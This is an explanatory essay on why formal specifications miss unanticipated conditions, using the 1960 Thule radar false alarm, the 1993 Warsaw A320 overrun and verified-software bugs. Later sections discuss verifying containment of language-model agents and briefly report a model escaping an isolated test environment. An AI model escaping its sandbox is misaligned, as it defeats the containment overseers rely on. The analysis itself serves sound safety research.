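# Why formal specifications fail in unanticipated conditions, and what human situation awareness can and cannot add

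## What does it mean to prove a system correct, and where does a person come in?

Safety-critical systems, such as flight controls, railway signals, automated cars and missile warning networks, are those whose failure can kill people or do comparable damage. Engineers build them to written requirements and check them against assumptions about the conditions they will operate in. The strictest kind of check is formal verification, in which engineers write the requirements in a mathematical language and prove that the design or the program meets them. Since at least the 1980s, some people have argued that nobody can certify either the requirements or the assumptions as complete, so a person who understands what is going on will have to handle some situations. They often cite a false alarm from 1960 as an example.

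### The alarm at Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of three radar stations that the United States built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960. Each of its four search radars swept two flat fans of pulses across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study. Computers were to use the position, course and speed of any object crossing the fans to calculate its trajectory and predict where it would land, at least 15 minutes before impact.

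On 5 October the moon rose into the fan-shaped radar beams. The alarm at the Colorado Springs operations centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, went to level five, the highest then in use. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty of a massive Soviet attack as 99.9 percent.

Nothing had broken. A pulse radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the estimated range of the Thule search radars, returns in about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the moon's echo could look like a newer pulse returning from something much closer. The engineer Brainerd Holmes worked out the cause from a description over the telephone. *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of him, says the radars "worked up to every specification".

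In the version that made the case famous, told by Smith (1985) in *The Limits of Correctness*, the officers who conferred about the threat disbelieved the alarm on common-sense grounds: international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, a fact no radar could have supplied. Smith wrote the paper for a congress of physicians against nuclear war, and his source is a book that drew on newspaper stories of December 1960. Ray gives a plainer reason, which is that the staff treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed it. Time's *Television Actuals*, on a CBS re-creation of the night, gives the same reason and adds that the computers showed no point of origin either.

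The two versions are compatible but support different conclusions. The missing impact predictions were part of the system's own output, so a designer could have programmed the alarm to wait for them. *BMEWS*, a memoir by a former Thule technician (McManus, 1996), likewise says that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings did not fit a real threat. So at least some of what people contributed that night was a check that the machine could have made but did not.

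The other accounts disagree on details. A press clipping, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, reports that the radar signalled one missile, while the CBS programme reported more than a hundred objects and McManus reports thousands of warnings. Wright notes that some accounts describe calm and others something close to panic. McManus also sets the scene in Cheyenne Mountain, where officers supposedly locked the doors for hours, but Ray places the 1960 operations centre in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. The official history is the safest guide where they differ.

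Someone could have foreseen the problem. *Radar Reaches the Moon* (Radio News, 1946) had described Army engineers bouncing a signal off the moon fourteen years earlier. *Lunar Radio Echoes* (Trexler, 1958) reported six years of such work at the Naval Research Laboratory, at frequencies from 30 to 3,000 megacycles, a range that includes the 404 to 446 megacycles at which the Thule radars operated. In this report, an unanticipated condition is a situation that the requirements or the designers' assumptions leave out, whether or not someone could have thought of it.

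### What a proof establishes

A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of what a system must do, and engineers can try to prove that the system's design or code meets it. It defines the required result but not how to achieve it. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification requires one delivery at each store by the shortest total route, while the program has to list the turns.

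Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (*Reality Is the Final Verifier*, 2026) offer a compact notation for what such a proof connects and what it leaves out. They developed it for software written by AI agents, but it fits older systems just as well.

| Symbol | Meaning | At Thule |
|---|---|---|
| I, intent | What the responsible people want the system to do. No document records it in full. | Warn of a missile attack, and of nothing else |
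| R, requirements | The recorded statement of acceptable behaviour | Watch the likely missile paths in all weathers; reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena |
| W, world | Everything in the place where the system runs, known or unknown | A sky with a moon in it |
| M, environment model | The conditions and mechanisms that designers assume when they check the system | Apparently, a sky in which no strong echo comes from as far away as the moon |
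| P, program (or implementation) | The code and configuration that run | The processing that turned echoes into alarm levels |

Call one complete history of the program, with all its inputs, timings and faults, an execution. A correctness proof then establishes exactly this:

$$\text{for every execution } e \text{ of } P \text{ that } M \text{ admits, } e \text{ satisfies } R.$$

Testing tries only some executions, so a program can pass its tests and still violate its requirements under conditions that the model includes. Krentsel and colleagues call this shortfall the evaluation gap. A sound proof closes it, provided that the proof system and the software that checks the proof are correct. Engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

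The people who will depend on the system want something else, though. They want P to do what I requires in W. To get there from the proof, one needs two further premises:

- Every execution that can happen in W is one that M admits.
- Every execution that satisfies R is one that the responsible people would accept.

A model gap is a difference between the environment model and the world in which the system runs. It exists if an execution in W falls outside M. A requirement gap is a difference between the stated requirements and what people want, and it exists if an execution satisfies R but people would still reject it. The proof takes R and M as given, so it provides no evidence that either is right. Not every gap does harm. A model has to leave things out to be usable, and a system may run for its whole life without meeting the condition its designers forgot.

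Smith illustrates the requirement gap with a factoring program. Its specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14 instead of the 2 and 7 the programmer hoped for. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. Even after the programmer adds that condition, a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the specification. Smith thought computer scientists should use the term "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" for such proofs, because they show that two formal descriptions agree.

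### Both gaps at one traffic light

Another of Smith's examples shows both gaps at a single junction. Many traffic lights detect waiting vehicles with metal sensors under the road, but bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger them. Smith also once saw the cross-traffic get a green light when a tractor was only halfway across, because the tractor moved more slowly than the system's timing allowed for.

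In this notation, suppose R has two clauses (the numbers are invented). The first is that whenever a detector registers a vehicle, that approach gets a green light within 90 seconds. The second is that one road never gets a green light while a vehicle from the other road is still in the junction. Suppose also that M includes the assumption that any vehicle clears the junction within five seconds of its light turning red. A programmer who keeps all the lights red for five seconds between phases can prove that the controller satisfies both clauses.

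A cyclist arrives at night on an empty road and waits forever for a green light. The controller has not violated R, because the detector registered nothing and the 90 seconds never began. The people who commissioned the light would still call this a failure, so this is a requirement gap. The tractor takes twelve seconds to cross, and the other road's light turns green while it is still crossing. The controller violates R here, but in an execution that M ruled out, so this is a model gap.

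Rewriting the first clause so that every road user who arrives gets a green light within 90 seconds would bring R closer to the intent, but it would not help the cyclist. The program still registers arrivals only through the detector, so the proof holds only if M assumes that everyone who arrives sets the detector off, which is false of bicycles. The engineer has turned the requirement gap into a model gap. To help the cyclist, someone has to notice them and then change the sensor or the program.

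The Thule false alarm can also be read in two ways. If the Air Force's 1957 requirement covered only the sources of false alarm that Ray lists, meteors and atmospheric phenomena, then the omission of the moon was a gap in the requirement. If it covered false alarms in general, the fault was in the model, which is how Smith classifies it. Nobody had proved the 1960 system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem, because the program and the specification would have used the same model of the sky.

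Once engineers know of a model gap, they can narrow it by changing the system or its surroundings, and they did both in the months after the alarm. McManus describes the "Moon Gater", a device that shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half so that the moon's late echoes no longer counted. Vehicles near the antennas then set off false alarms, as did signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, so the engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. In July 1961 they modified the equipment again to deal with satellites and their fragments, which caused the next problems. Ray describes each problem as one that staff met in operation and then fixed.

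### What the person brings

Until those repairs were in place, only the staff's understanding of what was happening could prevent a response to a false alarm. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The usual definition, by Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels.

Perception is noticing the relevant facts. At NORAD, these included the level-five alarm and the absence of impact predictions. It is easy to overlook missing information when a display is full of warnings.

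Comprehension is working out what the facts mean together. The alarm was at the highest level, but nothing was predicted to land, the station had been in service for four days, and the Soviet leader was on American soil. These facts did not indicate an attack. Holmes understood more than the staff because he identified the moon as the cause, but they could reach that judgement and decide not to respond without knowing the cause.

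Projection is anticipating what will happen next. Anyone who knew how the system treated a real missile would expect it to predict impact points after the first detections, and could watch for them. Later the Thule crews routinely used projection, forecasting when the moon would rise in a radar's sector and switching the Moon Gater on.

The radar network only gave warnings, so the officers in Colorado held the decision from the start and did not have to take it over from a machine. People in later systems often lack that advantage. Describing systems in which the automation itself acts, such as self-driving cars, requires three more terms. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which designers intend an automated system to work. A fallback is whatever acts when the main automation cannot continue, which may be a person, a simpler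 controller, or a procedure that brings the system to a safe stop. In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person during operation.

### The claim to be tested

Governments have openly relied on this kind of human judgement. After a faulty 46-cent chip produced new false warnings in 1980, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that "we must continue to place our confidence in the human element" of the warning system. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) includes both that advice and the doubts of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who points out that officials might have been jumpier if the false alerts had come during serious tension with Moscow. His objection also applies to Thule, because Khrushchev's visit to New York was reassuring only while it lasted.

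Brown's advice runs together three claims, and the evidence for one of them does little for the others.

1. Specifications are incomplete. For any system that works in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that the requirements capture everything people want or that the environment model covers everything the system will meet.
2. People can fill the gap. Someone who understands the situation can recognise a condition that the designers left out and respond to it better than the automation would. This does not follow from incompleteness, since people also reason from partial models, as Smith himself insists.
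3. Designers can arrange for people to do so. They can put a person in a position to notice the problem in time, with the information, the practice and the authority to act on it. A person might be quite capable of the right judgement and still fail here, for instance because the automation had worked well for so long that nobody was watching when it stopped.

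## Why can a specification not cover every condition?

The claim that nobody can certify a specification as complete rests mainly on an argument Smith made in 1985. He begins with the modeling a designer has to do before writing any program. For a machine that gives patients a drug, the designer has to model how the body absorbs it, perhaps as a number proportional to the patient's weight, and will ignore the patient's taste in music. Smith calls such models partial and thinks they have to be.

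A program's model is partial, but its actions take effect in the full situation. The program calculates with a patient's weight, but the drug enters a whole person, who may have an allergy or a second prescription that the model left out. As Smith puts it, we plug computers in. They then land real planes and control real missiles, and anything in their surroundings can affect the result, whether or not the model includes it.

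A proof of correctness relates a program to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Mathematicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation does not supply one, because engineers build the simulator from a model too, so a simulated test again checks the program only against a model.

That is why a proof does not reveal gaps in the model. Smith expects even careful designers to leave such gaps, and his example is a contract for a refrigerator. The refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and have a volume of half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet those terms with a well-chilled plastic bag, or with a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would break the temperature clause if the customer put a running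 toaster inside it, so the contract must also describe proper use, and therefore some of the world around the refrigerator. The difficulty of completing the contract does not depend on accepting Smith's general philosophy of models.

### How a valid proof can fail to protect anyone

In the 1990s two software engineers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, put much the same worry in terms that engineers could use. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson defines a requirement as a relationship that people want to hold among things in the environment, and a specification as machine behaviour that is enough to bring it about. The specification may mention only things that the machine shares with the environment, such as a sensor reading, and may constrain only things that the machine controls, such as a relay. Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that a programmer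 can then build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

Keep R for the requirements, M for the assumptions about the environment and P for the program, and write S for this narrower kind of specification. Engineers then have two things to prove:

$$M \wedge S \Rightarrow R \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \Rightarrow S.$$

The first is that if the assumptions hold and the machine behaves as specified, people get what they required. The second is that the program does behave as specified. Take an industrial oven large enough to walk into (an invented example):

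- R: the heating is never on while anyone is inside.
- S: the heating is off whenever the door sensor reads "open".
- M: the sensor reads "open" whenever the door is open, and the door stays open for as long as anyone is inside.

The proof is short. If someone is inside, the door is open, so the sensor reads "open", so the heating is off.

Now a technician goes in on a cold morning and pulls the door shut behind him. The sensor reads "closed" and the heating comes on. The program has satisfied S, so the second proof still holds. The first holds too, because it covered only cases in which the door stays open. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The oven's safety argument was valid but never sound. Bad assumptions can even make a proof easier, because any requirement follows from two assumptions that contradict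 each other.

The engineers could fit a stop button inside the oven and replace the false assumption with a better one, that anyone inside can reach the button, but this fails if the person has fainted. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following Zave and Jackson, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. The difficulty is that someone has to decide what is relevant before the system has run. Zave says that their joint paper shows the environment to be "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. That leaves the programmer's part of the job, ensuring that the program meets the specification (P ⇒ S), as the part where mathematics helps most and the danger is often least.

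### Thirty conditions and a thirty-first

This difficulty is separate from the number of situations a system can meet, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the oven's controller has to deal with thirty yes/no conditions, such as whether the sensor reads "open", whether the fan is running and whether the power has dipped. They can combine in 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ways. A test rig that tried a thousand combinations a second would need about twelve days to get through them, and with sixty conditions it would need about 37 million years.

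A proof can cover the billion combinations in two short cases instead of checking them one at a time. If the sensor reads "open", S keeps the heating off whatever the other twenty-nine conditions are, which settles 536,870,912 combinations. If the sensor reads "closed", M implies that the door is closed and nobody is inside, which settles the rest.

Whether someone has pulled the door shut from inside is a thirty-first condition. If the engineers had listed it as a possibility, the number of combinations would have doubled, and the proof would have failed at the second case, alerting them to the problem. Because they did not list it, the proof succeeds, and a faster computer would only have completed the same proof sooner.

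Proofs about real systems are usually long, and some are infeasible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the difficulty of verifying a target from the difficulty of specifying one, and cites a result that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. With every known method, the time required can therefore increase extremely quickly as the network grows. Better methods or narrower questions can sometimes make verification easier, but they don't help with a condition that nobody included in the specification.

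Other fields have their own names for the problem of conditions missing from a specification. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote about the qualification problem, which Krentsel and colleagues describe as the difficulty of stating every condition under which an intended outcome should hold. The usual example is a rowing boat. It will take you across the river if it has oars, if the oars fit the rowlocks and if the hull has no hole, and the list can always be extended. You could end it with "and if nothing else prevents it", but nobody could check that before setting out.

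Economists who study incomplete contracts start from the fact that the parties cannot specify every contingency that might matter to them. Krentsel and colleagues cite a paper by Oliver Hart and John Moore with "renegotiation" in its title. Two firms can renegotiate when something happens that their contract left out, but a program keeps running unless its designers have arranged for a person or some other fallback to step in.

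Krentsel and colleagues argue from these observations that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Certifying that there is no model gap would require showing that M includes every condition that matters. Reasoning inside M cannot show this, because the claim is about what M leaves out. Adding the missing conditions raises the same question about the larger model, and a formal description of the world would be another model. Testing the system in the real world helps only partly, because some conditions, such as large outages, are too costly or dangerous to stage, and others do not exist yet. People may also change their behaviour because the system is there.

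Requirements are hard to state in full, partly because people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind the judgement. Few people would think to write down that a database must keep the values its users give it. People also find out what they want as they go along. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an automated agent has paid out a four-figure one. Engineers might train a separate program to predict what people would accept, but many predictors will fit the same past judgements and then give different answers for a new case.

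### "Nobody promised that"

Some specialists in formal verification have replied that they never claimed otherwise. Some did so angrily in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional computing society, after it published "Program Verification: The Very Idea" in September 1988. In that article, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification cannot guarantee how any program will perform on a physical machine.

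The following March, ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man. They wrote that he had cited nobody who claimed "conclusive absolute verification", while many technical papers carefully described the limits of proof.

In a reply printed below *Editorial Process Verification*, Fetzer said that work he had cited by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra contained the idea, if not the phrase. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which does apply but is never conclusive. He also invited the ten signers to ride along with cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight and verify the programs on the way. The editor in chief, Peter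 Denning, told both sides that it was time to talk and stood by the article, which had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

Fetzer and the ten researchers who replied to him hardly differed on the logic. Fetzer was mostly concerned with the step from a program to the chip that runs it, and Smith with the step from a model of the sky to the real sky, which includes the moon. Both steps lead from mathematics to something physical, and the ten did not claim that a proof covers either. One of them, Nancy Leveson, later wrote in the same magazine that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight), which is close to Smith's own wording. So the reply shows that the researchers were not overclaiming, but it does not weaken Smith's argument. The misunderstanding that worried Fetzer is a risk mainly for people outside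 the field, who hear that engineers have "proved" a system correct and think this guarantees what will happen.

### Where the gaps do close

*Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) goes further and argues that Smith is wrong about some systems. If the requirement is purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, there is no outside world for a model to misdescribe. Engineers can then prove that the program does what people want, provided the hardware works. Ladkin shows that they can also account for hardware failure by proving the statement "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". If the answer is ever wrong, they know that the hardware is at fault and not the program.

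Krentsel and colleagues accept exceptions of this kind. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, for which the whole intent is that it should output (x + y) mod 256. The model can include all 65,536 possible input pairs, and both gaps close, but only for that property. The circuit's speed and its ability to work when hot each need their own requirements and model. Checking a mathematical proof inside a fixed formal system is similar, although a person can still translate the original conjecture into the wrong formula.

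Ladkin also disputes the first step of Smith's argument. Smith wrote that abstraction does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". Ladkin answers that leaving something out does not make a statement false. If he says his jacket is red, the statement is just as true whether or not he mentions the pockets.

He is right about the jacket, and his point helps locate the problem more exactly than Smith did. A valid proof from true premises never reaches a false conclusion, however much the premises leave out. But "the door has a sensor", though true, is far too weak to show that nobody will get burned. To prove R, the engineers needed a much broader premise, that the door stays open whenever anyone is inside, which covers every technician on every future cold morning. "My jacket will keep me dry" also makes a claim about future conditions, unlike "my jacket is red", and its truth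 depends on seams the speaker never mentioned.

Ladkin also borrows an argument from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If designers knew the world only through their models, they could not tell whether a model resembled it, so they must also have some direct access to the world. This seems right, and it somewhat supports the idea that a person can notice when a model is wrong, but it does not show that anyone will be looking at the feature that matters. Ladkin grants that for drug dispensers and missile-warning systems, two of Smith's examples, people may be unable to establish exactly whether the system does what they intend. His reply therefore applies to adders and some mathematical software, but not to most systems that can kill somebody.

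### Assuming the worst

Engineers can try to rely on fewer sweeping premises. The fewer situations M rules out, the more likely M is to be true, but the harder R is to prove. For example, an engineer who assumes that somebody may be inside the oven at any moment, whatever the sensor reads, can prove the oven safe only if it is never switched on.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes a case where the trade-off is more favorable. It concerns AI agents, which are language models that act on the world through other software. The proof assumes nothing about what the language model will request, and it covers every request that the surrounding software can accept. In the demonstration, that software is PocketFlow, a small framework whose interface has four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list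 and take only a limited number of steps.

Moon and Varshney's proof compares the software with a simpler, abstract machine. They prove that each step of the abstract machine obeys the policy, whatever request arrives. They then prove that each step of the detailed model of the software matches an abstract step, and obeys the policy if the abstract step does. By induction, no sequence of requests leads to a forbidden action, however long or carefully designed it is. The proof checker took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the software.

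This is a real gain because the guarantee does not weaken as the language model becomes more capable. But it still depends on assumptions about things other than the model, including that every effect the agent can have passes through the verified software. A bug in the operating system or a direct network connection would break that assumption. Evaluators at OpenAI relied on a comparable assumption in July 2026, when a model got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Krentsel and colleagues classify that incident partly as a model gap.

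The policy also has to express what people want, and in Moon and Varshney's experiment some policies did not. Language models wrote the specifications from a template. When the template had no field for something the agent could do, and the model was given the code it was specifying, the model left the nearest field blank. The policy then placed a condition on the entries of an empty record. Such a condition is automatically true, so the proof checker and three separate tests of the specification's quality accepted it, even though the policy did not check the action.

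A narrow interface also narrows what the proof covers. An agent with permission to email an approved address can still send it a lie, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their claims. In Jackson's terms, they have a strong result about S, but deriving most of what people care about from it still requires assumptions about the world.

The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, would supply those assumptions mathematically. It calls for a model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification under the model. A cautious model could allow for many possible futures, but, as with the oven, the more it allows, the less anyone can prove.

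The most obvious objection is to the world model. Leveson, writing about software in general and quoted by egdaylight, said, "Complete discrete mathematical models do not exist of complex physical systems." Krentsel and colleagues expect world models learned from video and interaction to narrow the model gap for robots and cars, but they point out that the work then shifts to checking the learned model against reality. A good but incomplete model could still catch many dangerous plans, so the programme may still be useful, but both criticisms count against the word "guaranteed" in its everyday sense.

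Containment verification delivers one small piece of the programme. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified writing specifications and proofs as a bottleneck, and Moon and Varshney used language models for much of that work. They did so for a deliberately minimal framework, and list larger commercial ones as future work. They also made progress by choosing properties that need almost no model of the outside world. Such a model would be the hardest part of the full programme to supply.

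### Theorems about a different limit

Two 2026 papers may look like mathematical proofs of Smith's conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Because of a second classical result, by Boris Trakhtenbrot, considering only finite machines does not avoid the problem if the question is whether a statement holds for all of them at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for any single fixed finite system, though the calculation may be impractically long.

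Engineers need to verify a particular program, so they rarely need a method that works for every possible one. They can write that program in a way that makes the proof feasible, as the builders of the seL4 kernel did.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a measure of how hard a string of symbols is to compress. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let x record one case (an input, the system's output and the policy), and let C(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for any fixed and sound verifier and every large enough n, the verifier can prove no statement of the form

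$$C(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Suppose a formal system could prove, for some large n, a statement of the form K(x) > n, meaning that no program of n symbols or fewer prints x. Then a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program needs a fixed number of symbols, plus about log n more to write down n. For large n that total is less than n, so K(x) > n is false.

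The argument does not depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove K(x) > n once n is large enough, and adding another condition to an unprovable statement leaves it unprovable. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this does not follow. If the policy requires a car to keep ten metres from the vehicle in front, a verifier can compare the recorded distance with ten metres, however random the rest of the record is.

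Both papers also start from a given safety property, so neither addresses whether it is the right property or whether a model leaves something out. If engineers had a machine that answered every mathematical question correctly, the limits of Rice and Chaitin would no longer constrain them, but their model could still leave out the technician in the oven.

### Designing people out or in

Despite these replies, Smith's conclusion still holds for systems whose requirements concern effects in an open world, because no proof can establish its own assumptions about that world and no amount of testing can show that nothing outside those assumptions matters. The conclusion is about certainty and can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail. Neither a lift nor a missile-warning network can be certified in this sense, but most people are right to worry more about the missile-warning network.

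Smith still valued proofs as a discipline, because attempting one forces people to set out their model explicitly and often uncovers simple bugs. He also observed that engineers usually accept a program because it has worked reliably in its intended setting for a long time. Such a record can justify a good deal of confidence without any proof, but some systems cannot build one up. Smith's example was the missile defence system then under discussion in the United States, with an estimated ten million lines of code that nobody could test under a real attack.

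Smith saw a dilemma in putting a person in charge of such systems. Little about human behaviour can be proved, so designers can be more confident in how a system will perform if they leave no room for people to intervene, but then nobody can correct its mistakes. Allowing intervention makes correction possible but also introduces the risk of human error. Smith mentions the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the design gave the operators considerable scope to intervene and they failed to act "appropriately".

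Designers can try to avoid the choice by specifying what the machine will do in response to each action of its operators. Smith thought they would then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, when they needed to prove that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real. Ladkin thinks the approach loses no rigour, because engineers can still prove that the system and its surroundings will behave as they should if the operators do what their own specification requires. The idea is practical, since parts of the crew manual for the Airbus A320 already exist in formal language. Ladkin treats whether the crew will follow the manual as a separate question.

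Ladkin's conditional works for duties that someone can write down, such as pressing the stop button when a lamp lights. In the argument from incompleteness, people are needed for a different duty, which is to notice whatever the designers did not think of and respond sensibly. Nobody can write a precise specification for that. If designers could say in advance what the operator should look for and do, they could add it to M and S and program the machine to do it. So the more a design relies on people to handle unanticipated conditions, the less any proof can cover what they will contribute.

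People also create unanticipated conditions. Smith describes an operator in the American warning system who mounted a training tape on a spare computer. The tape simulated a full-scale Soviet attack. The main computer then developed a fault, the spare took over automatically, and the staff briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack.

Smith thought the limits he had described also applied to people. He wrote that when we send a soldier to war, we know the orders will be incomplete and rely on the soldier's judgement to fill the gaps, but we do not expect the soldier always to be correct. He was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds to annihilate Europe as about a computer doing it. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

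## How often is the specification what fails?

Finding out how often omissions do harm requires studying failures, because the argument for incompleteness gives no rate. The 1993 crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw is a good first case because the landing software central to it worked as specified.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

An airliner slows down after landing with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and add drag, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the Airbus A320's computers kept both shut until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

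The official Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed and put online, gives the conditions. Write $F_L$ and $F_R$ for the load in kilograms on the left and right main landing gear, and $v_L$ and $v_R$ for the speed of their wheels in knots. Once the crew had selected the spoilers, they would rise if

$$(F_L \ge 6300 \wedge F_R \ge 6300) \;\vee\; (v_L > 72 \wedge v_R > 72).$$

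The reversers had a stricter condition, with no alternative based on wheel speed:

$$F_L \ge 6300 \wedge F_R \ge 6300.$$

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and expected a crosswind. They added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and lowered the right wing into the wind, a standard technique. But a storm front was crossing the airfield, and by touchdown they had an 18-knot tailwind.

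The right wheels touched first and pressed down hard enough to trip the sensor on that side, but the left leg carried too little weight to trip its own. The loads required on the two legs add up to 12.6 tonnes, just over a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes, but at that speed the wings were still producing a lot of lift. Raising the spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but the spoilers could not rise until the wheels carried enough weight.

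The alternative condition did not help. A wheel rolling freely at 170 knots turns at far more than 72 knots, but heavy rain had left a layer of water on the runway, and a tyre can slide on water without spinning up. The left wheels were not properly on the runway.

| Time (UTC) | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch |
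| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew set reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main wheels touch |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | about 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels touched. When they did not work, he called on the other pilot to help. The official report is inconsistent about why the brakes did not work. Its narrative gives the condition as a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its section on the braking system rules that out and gives a threshold of 80 percent of a reference speed the brake computer calculates. In either case the wheels had to be turning. According to a synopsis from the University of Bielefeld, effective wheel braking began 13 seconds after touchdown. The crew could not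 override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

The aircraft used 755 metres of runway in the nine seconds between the two touchdowns. It ran off the end, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people aboard died, a passenger and the training captain in the right-hand seat.

In Jackson's terms, the machine satisfied its specification, but an assumption about the world was false. The designers had assumed that a landed aircraft is either pressing on both legs or spinning both sets of wheels. This aircraft did neither for nine seconds, so the accident counts as a model gap.

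Leyman (1996), who had been responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, warns in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that nobody can judge whether an effect is important without numbers. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. After the left wheels touched, the aircraft slowed from 79 to 37 metres per second over the last 1,275 metres, averaging about 1.9 metres per second squared. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, when it was moving at 87 metres per second, it would have needed roughly 2,000 metres to stop, and it had 2,030. So the delay probably decided the outcome, but by a narrow margin. By the same arithmetic, an aircraft landing 20 knots slower would have stopped in time even with the delay.

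The Polish investigators named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause, and added that the aircraft's design and gaps in its operations manual had affected what the crew did. They had good reasons to criticise the crew, because a cockpit display showed a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, the pilots had switched off their weather radar, and they could still have abandoned the landing.

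But the pilots' instructions were also incomplete. The manual allowed the extra 20 knots without explaining how to calculate the extra runway needed, although it gave corrections for much less important factors. Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin later made a formal causal analysis of the accident. According to the University of Bielefeld, their analysis exposed fundamental factors that appear in the official report but not in its list of causes. A count of accidents by official cause would classify this one as pilot error.

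### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

A single accident cannot give a rate either. Searching several systems for faults, whether or not anything has gone wrong, is more informative. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. The computers follow rules called protocols, which programmers often get wrong.

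The researchers read the code, ran it on deliberately unreliable networks and disks, and checked whether bugs from one system also existed in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the interface code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

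The interface bugs resemble the false assumption at Warsaw. Verdi's server was written to expect that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when the network delivered a request in pieces. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate messages and could overwrite new data with old. Another crash came from code that the tools had generated from a verified source. A function ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the verification had not covered memory use.

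The number of specification failures among the sixteen bugs is two if we count only faulty statements of requirements, and thirteen if we include false assumptions about the system's surroundings. The other three bugs undermined the checking. In IronFleet, a build tool reported that a program had passed whenever the theorem prover crashed, even if the program asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

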